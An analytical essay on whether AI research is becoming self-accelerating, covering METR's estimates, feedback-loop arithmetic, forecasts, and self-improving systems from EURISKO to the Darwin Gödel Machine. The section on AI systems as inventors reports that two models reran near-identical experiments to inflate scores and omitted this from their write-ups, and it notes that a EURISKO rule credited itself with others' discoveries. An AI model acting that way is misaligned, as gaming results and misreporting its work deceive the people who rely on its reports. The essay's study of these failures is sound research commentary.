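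A constant 16-fold gap between benchmarks and research work would not count against acceleration. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so at 3.6 months each, research work would follow the same curve about 14 months later. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, and reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Naam also finds in Google's internal data that real work is much messier than the tests. Four months is a short period, and the newer models may have had harder tasks. Still, the research loop depends on this kind of work, so a lasting gap in growth rates would be strong evidence that the benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration.

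Other evidence suggests that AI can pass a test without doing useful work. METR's *Notes* summarises an experiment in which maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's record of its own research, but Naam points out that the company reported no case in which Claude completed a task fully autonomously.

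Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics are not improving much faster than before, although AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test made of questions with known answers cannot measure this change. Because the benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks, the true acceleration could be higher or lower than they indicate.

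### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam estimated in September 2026, before METR's report, that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. On a scale where the threshold is 1, that is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 9% where 15% is needed, which is a strength of 0.6.

METR's finding is compatible with a loop below the threshold, because a weak loop still raises the growth rate. Suppose efficiency would grow at a rate g₀ from steady growth in staff and chips alone. That growth makes AI better at research, which adds sg₀, where s is the strength of the loop. The addition improves AI further and adds s²g₀, and so on. For s below 1 the total is

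g = g₀(1 + s + s² + …) = g₀/(1 − s)

At the strengths in Naam's range, the feedback loop would make growth 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run as it would otherwise be. At a strength of 0.6, growth would be 2.5 times as fast. A lasting 1.7-fold gain from AI, the size METR's figures imply, would require a strength of only about 0.4. In each case the growth rate rises to a new level and stays there.

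So a doubled pace, even if AI caused it, doesn't show that the acceleration will continue. It suggests that Naam's estimate was too low for Anthropic, unless much of the gain was temporary. The formula also treats s as fixed, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the productivity gain from each point had been rising. If AI takes over more of the research, s could rise past 1, and the sum would be infinite.

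### What the acceleration costs

The calculation assumes that outside inputs keep growing at the same rate, which may not be true. Noahpinion reports that Garicano and Imas found that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and that they also fitted an economic model of the research loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If the pace of progress doubles and each unit costs 50% more, research spending has to triple. An acceleration that depends on higher spending will end when companies' budgets stop growing fast enough, unless AI itself lowers the cost of research.

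Hyperdimensional cites two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who raised similar doubts about METR's report. One objection was that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses this only in part, because a company also needs chips for experiments and for running the AI that assists its researchers. If Anthropic gives each researcher ten times as many Claude agents, the resulting progress comes from both AI and more compute.

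METR had figures on agent spending and on compute in several areas, so it could account for some of this, but readers of the public version can't. For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant question is how fast Anthropic would progress if all its hardware stayed fixed, which can't be inferred from a doubled pace while hardware was growing rapidly.

### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project gave METR's result much more weight. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), everyone involved judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had earlier given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

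Their main reason is the estimate that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. In the group's AI 2027 scenario, research reaches about twice its normal speed in early 2027. If Anthropic reached that point in October 2026, events are a few months ahead of the scenario. Each later stage would then come sooner, because the starting point is earlier and because the scenario assumes that faster research quickly produces AI that speeds up research further.

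The first step of this argument has fairly good support, but the second relies on returns that METR did not measure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but gives less than even odds that AI fully automates AI research in 2027. He also warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration greatly change the date. In February 2026, a simple model by Thomas Kwa of METR had predicted 99% automation in about 2032.

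Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's records of who does its research and projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027. These forecasts rest largely on the same data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If Anthropic's year was unusual, all of them will be wrong.

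### Predictions for the next two years

The competing explanations predict different growth rates from here. Let the pace before October 2025 be 1, and let P be the progress made after October 2026, measured in years at that old pace. If the recent gain was a one-time jump, the pace returns to 1. If it was a lasting rise to a new exponential rate, the pace stays at 2. For the hyperexponential case, suppose the pace doubles again with every four old-style years of progress, so that

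dP/dt = 2 × 2^(P/4)

The table shows time horizons at each pace, starting from METR's 27 hours, with an assumed doubling time of 7.2 months at the old pace and 3.6 months at twice that pace.

| Explanation | Average pace, first year | Average pace, second year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 1.0 | 1.0 | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| Steady exponential at the new rate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
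| Hyperexponential | 2.5 | 4.4 | 460 hours | 71,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the last figure is about 35 years of work. The formula behind it reaches infinity after 2.9 years, so it can describe only the early part of an acceleration. Weaker feedback would take longer to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

METR's interval for a year of Anthropic's scores, from 1.5 to 2.8, suggests how precise such a test could be. Another year of similar data should distinguish a return to the old pace from a lasting increase, but probably could not distinguish 2.0 from 2.5. The second year should make that distinction, since 4.4 is far outside the interval around 2. A pace that fell below 1 would suggest saturation, provided that the tests still had enough hard questions.

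To tell whether AI progress has begun to speed itself up, researchers would have to track total compute alongside that progress, including the chips that run AI agents, and check whether success on real research tasks rises with benchmark scores. They would also need to know whether companies were deliberately slowing down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. If companies do so, progress could slow in 2027 even if AI is doing more to speed up AI research.

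## Software that improves software, and how far ordinary software is a guide

People used programs to write better programs for decades before AI companies began measuring how much AI speeds up their own research. Some of those older feedback loops are simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### The gain of one pass

Loop gain measures how much one improvement speeds up work on the next. If developers double a program's speed, and the faster program then helps them find a further improvement worth half a doubling, the loop gain is 0.5. This is the same quantity as the strength s in the formula for a self-reinforcing growth rate, applied to one improvement at a time.

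If the first pass doubles a program's speed and each later pass yields half as many doublings as the one before, the total approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 doublings, so the program never becomes more than four times as fast. In general, if each pass yields s times as many doublings as the one before, and this loop gain s is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − s) times the doublings from the first pass.

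| Loop gain | First four improvements, in doublings | Total doublings | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | 1.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | no limit | no limit |

A finite total can still be large. With a loop gain of 0.9, the fifth improvement is 66% as big as the first, so a short record of the loop could easily be mistaken for steady exponential growth. An observer would notice that the improvements were shrinking if the loop gain were 0.5, because the fifth would be only 6% as big as the first.

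These totals follow from a single improvement. If people keep adding new improvements from outside the loop, the loop multiplies each one by the same factor.

### Compilers and EURISKO

A compiler is a program, so its developers can use it to compile its own source code. Suppose a new version contains an optimisation that makes every program it compiles run twice as fast. The developers first build the new version with the old one. This first copy produces fast programs but runs slowly, because the old compiler built it. They then use it to compile the same source code again, and this second copy runs twice as fast. A third copy, built with the second, is identical to it, because a compiler's output depends on its source code, not its speed. The developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, routinely compare the second and third copies, since any difference points to a bug.

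A faster compiler can still help people write the next optimisation, but only by shortening their wait. If they spend 5% of their working time waiting for the compiler, doubling its speed makes them about 2.6% faster. Often they don't get even that, because the compiler needs time to apply each optimisation. In the comparison of two versions of LLVM, the newer compiler produced slightly faster code but took twice as long to compile it.

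Around 1980 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called EURISKO that was meant to keep improving itself. His earlier program AM had explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code, following rules of thumb that Lenat had written. AM started well but then stopped making discoveries, and Lenat blamed the fixed rules. In EURISKO he stored the rules in the same form as everything else, so rules could change other rules, including those that guided the search.

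EURISKO's best-known success was helping Lenat design fleets for a naval war game with a long rulebook. The fleets won the US championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, because he inspected its results each morning and steered it away from dead ends.

EURISKO's self-improvement did not last. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as responsible for other rules' discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM had worked because its programs were short and written in a language well suited to mathematics, so a random change often produced something meaningful. As the programs grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, because he believed programs needed it before they could learn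 much on their own. Nobody measured EURISKO's progress in a way that could be plotted over time, so this account of why it stalled is mostly Lenat's own.

Language models have removed part of that obstacle. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a series of systems that replace random changes with edits proposed by a language model. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code, its edits usually at least make sense, even in long programs.

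### AlphaEvolve and the 1% saving

In AlphaEvolve, the system that found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, this is a case of an AI system improving the process that makes it.

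Making the kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1% because the kernel is a small part of the training run. If the kernel took a share p of the time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, training time falls by p(1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.19p. A 1% cut means p was about 5%, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. Brooks's ceiling on programming tools follows from the same arithmetic.

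Such a saving does little to speed up the next one. If Google used it to train the next model with 1% more compute, capability would rise by about 0.0017 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, where each unit of ln F adds 0.168. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year on this scale, so the 1% saving is equivalent to roughly one day of ordinary progress, which would hardly help the model find the next kernel any sooner.

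A second kind of feedback looks stronger. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. This directly speeds up work on the next improvement, though only for kernels and similar components. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%, and a scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Each of these savings applies to a single component that can be improved only so far.

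A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly used the system to help design its AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), a job that had previously taken people months. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether later passes produced larger or smaller gains than the first. The largest gains in training speed that it lists came from other companies, such as the payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google's engineers had probably tuned Gemini's training much more thoroughly than Klarna had tuned its model, leaving less room for improvement.

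Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience on a small scale in March 2026, when he let an agent experiment for about two days with the code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. The agent itself ran on a different, far larger model, so these changes did not make it better at finding further improvements.

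### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody could build a useful one, because such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead of requiring a proof that they will help.

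The system starts with a simple coding agent, a language model plus code that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from its archive and shows it the records of its own attempts at programming tasks. The agent proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the altered agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its test score. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance, so the system can return to an older line of agents when a newer one stops producing improvements.

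The run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The agents gave themselves finer control over reading and editing files, and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The table shows the starting agent and the best agent found, running on different models.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
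| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gain on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, fell from 24 points to 16.5 when Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on all the tasks. Some shrinkage is normal when a search keeps the top scorer from many candidates, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. The gain on SWE-bench may be overstated for the same reason.

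To find out whether self-improvement mattered, the team ran a second version in which the original agent wrote every modification. This version improved in the early rounds but soon levelled off. The full system overtook it and set a new best score some time after round 56, so better agents seemed to be better at making agents. This is direct evidence of a loop gain above zero, but it doesn't show whether the gain was near 1. The full system had no clear plateau, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run.

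The design limits how far the system can improve, because the language model never changes and the loop can only find better ways of using it. The best agent gained 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini, which suggests that the gain from such code depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues hope that future versions will rewrite the scripts that train the model. The system would then improve the model as well, but each round would cost far more.

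Several later systems have loosened other restrictions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set fixed rules for choosing which agent to modify. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to make modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This comes close to selecting for loop gain, since an agent with a modest score may produce better descendants than the current leader does. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

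These systems all raise scores on coding tests. Improving how models are trained is closer to what the research loop requires, and how well agents do at that depends on the standard of comparison. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026) applied a stricter standard, the expenditure horizon, which is roughly the budget above which people would make more progress than agents for the same money. After spending more than $10,000 on agents working on the speedrun, METR estimated a horizon of between $0 and $3,000.

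### AI systems as inventors

Research requires inventing new methods, not only tuning code to score well on a fixed measure. AI systems tried inventing new methods in two tests in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that compares models' work with a recent invention, the training method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Most reinforcement learning tells a model only whether an attempt succeeded. With this method, the model also learns from written feedback, such as error messages, without a stronger model to teach it. Epoch AI chose two models whose training data did not include the self-distillation paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

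GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied older techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments so that luck would raise their scores, which Fable 5 described in its own notes as fishing. Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out, much as EURISKO's rule had credited itself with discoveries it had not made.

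The models' difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not only in having one. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, though it was still below the original's. Fable 5.1 began to build the method but gave up after a few bad results.

The comparison is harsh in that Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, and most human teams with the same budget would not have invented its method either. A fairer standard would be the average result of several human teams starting from the same code. Owen and Bye also think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

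The other test used a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data that mislead a model. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

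They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But one agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Both used less than half of their budget for model use.

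The agents also had good criticism available. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, developers could use the judgements as a training signal and progress could be quick. They can't yet confirm the premise, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers.

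Two projects are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so the choice of model and software probably did not cause the failure. Unlike Epoch AI's models, the agents did not hide unfavourable results.

The more AI progress needs new ideas, the more these failures limit the research loop. As a rough measure of that need, new inventions supplied only about 14% of the doublings in the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents that only apply known ideas could in principle have produced the rest, but they would have slowed down once the published ideas ran out.

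OpenAI's account of its models fits this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the researchers responsible for the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas, and AI with helping to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some ideas came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said they had the idea themselves, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training still credited people with every idea they named.

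### A fixed task with a floor beneath it

None of the longer records of progress in ordinary software shows a rate of improvement that keeps rising. Anyone who expects AI to follow the same path has to assume that AI research shares the conditions behind those records. In those cases, the task stayed the same, the best algorithm used not much more than the minimum computation the task required, the finished programs did no research, and research effort grew only as budgets did.

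A sorting program always has the same job, so its developers can only make it more efficient. AI training is similar when its target is fixed. Entrants in the speedrun all aim for the same loss, and their gains came quickly at first and then more slowly, as they do for many ordinary programs.

AI companies usually use efficiency gains to build more capable models. When a model can do a new kind of work, there is no earlier model to compare it with, so measuring efficiency at old tasks misses much of the progress. But the makers of mathematical solvers also moved on to harder problems year after year, which kept their trend going after each problem became easy but did not make it accelerate. Moving to harder problems can therefore explain why AI progress lasts, but not why it should speed up. It would speed up only if the new abilities helped with research, whereas a solver's ability to schedule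 a larger fleet of aircraft doesn't help anyone write a solver.

The evidence that efficiency gains are close to a limit is even weaker. Some components of an AI system have a proven minimum amount of computation, but no useful minimum has been proven for AI training as a whole. Most of the bounds for textbook problems apply to exact answers on the worst possible input, and a language model can be useful without giving exact answers or handling the worst input. Forethought guesses that about 11 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain, or 37 doublings. At one doubling every 8.4 months, those gains would take 26 years. If only a hundredfold gain remained, it would still take more than four and a half years at that rate.

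A plateau could come much earlier if researchers ran out of ideas, and the history of ordinary software gives more reason to worry about that. The best known exponent for matrix multiplication stayed near 2.37 for almost 40 years, well above the proven lower bound of 2. A large part of the measured gain in AI came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, and no one can count on another change of that size.

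The same history also supports the opposite view, because an AI model ended the plateau at 2.37. A limit on what human specialists can find need not apply to AI systems. But a proof is easy to check, whereas testing a new training method can require a large and expensive experiment. AI systems may therefore get past plateaus in mathematics well before they do so in AI training.

### Programs that join the research staff

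An airline's solver is never used to develop the next solver, and people who expect AI to behave differently most often cite this difference. The difference is not absolute, since programmers have used compilers, debuggers and search engines to write better software for decades. All of these feedback loops had some gain, but none led to runaway improvement, because each tool sped up only part of the work. An AI agent could be another such tool, with a higher gain that is still below 1. The failures in both tests of invention favour this reading, as does the fact that most of OpenAI's ideas came from people.

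The argument against using ordinary software as a guide is that no earlier tool took over whole research tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures weaken Naam's suggestion that agents were hardly improving at real research work, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs.

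According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in some of its work, and that Claude can handle the incremental research between major changes in method. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design its successor without human help.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation would expand each leading company's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The number of agents is already rising fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than people in June but 3.1 times as many by the time of the company's September report. By October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, according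 to Infobae.

An agent's workday is worth much less than a person's, though. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, the agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a person per researcher. At 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, or about eight per working day, one agent workday is worth about a twelfth of a human one, so 100,000 agent workdays would add as much as 8,000 people. This is a crude estimate based on answers to a hypothetical question, and the value of each agent could fall as their number grows or rise as models improve. Still, 8,000 extra researchers would more than double the staff of a company with a few thousand people, an effect no solver or compiler has matched.

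So the past record is a poor guide on this point, but that doesn't mean the loop gain exceeds 1. Adding researchers speeds up progress permanently only if their number keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Effort that grows without a bigger budget

Research on ordinary software was done by paid people, so more research took more money. When Bixby could find no funding for linear programming software in the late 1980s, the existing software could not make up for the lack of money by improving itself.

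AI agents need chips and electricity instead of salaries. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of fixed ability about 3.2-fold a year. A company with a constant budget could therefore run about 3.2 times as many equally able agents after one year and about ten times as many after two. Nothing similar happened with solvers or compilers, and it is the best reason to expect AI research effort to grow by itself.

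So far, though, most of the growth has come from spending. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. Falling prices can't explain that rise, because the figure is in dollars. A 3.2-fold yearly gain in efficiency would add only about 10% a month to the amount of work each dollar buys. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day, double the level a month earlier. At that rate, a year's use would come to more than $8 million per person, an amount no company can keep doubling for long.

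Once spending levels off, agents and experiments will also compete for the same chips. The researchers who would give up 40% of their staff to keep their agents would give up only 30% of their compute, which suggests that they find compute harder to give up than staff. If a company moves chips from experiments to agents, it gets more ideas but tests fewer of them. Cheaper agents then add to progress mainly when they choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, and they did not do this well in either of the 2026 tests. In the shadow projects, the agents stopped experimenting too soon, with money left over.
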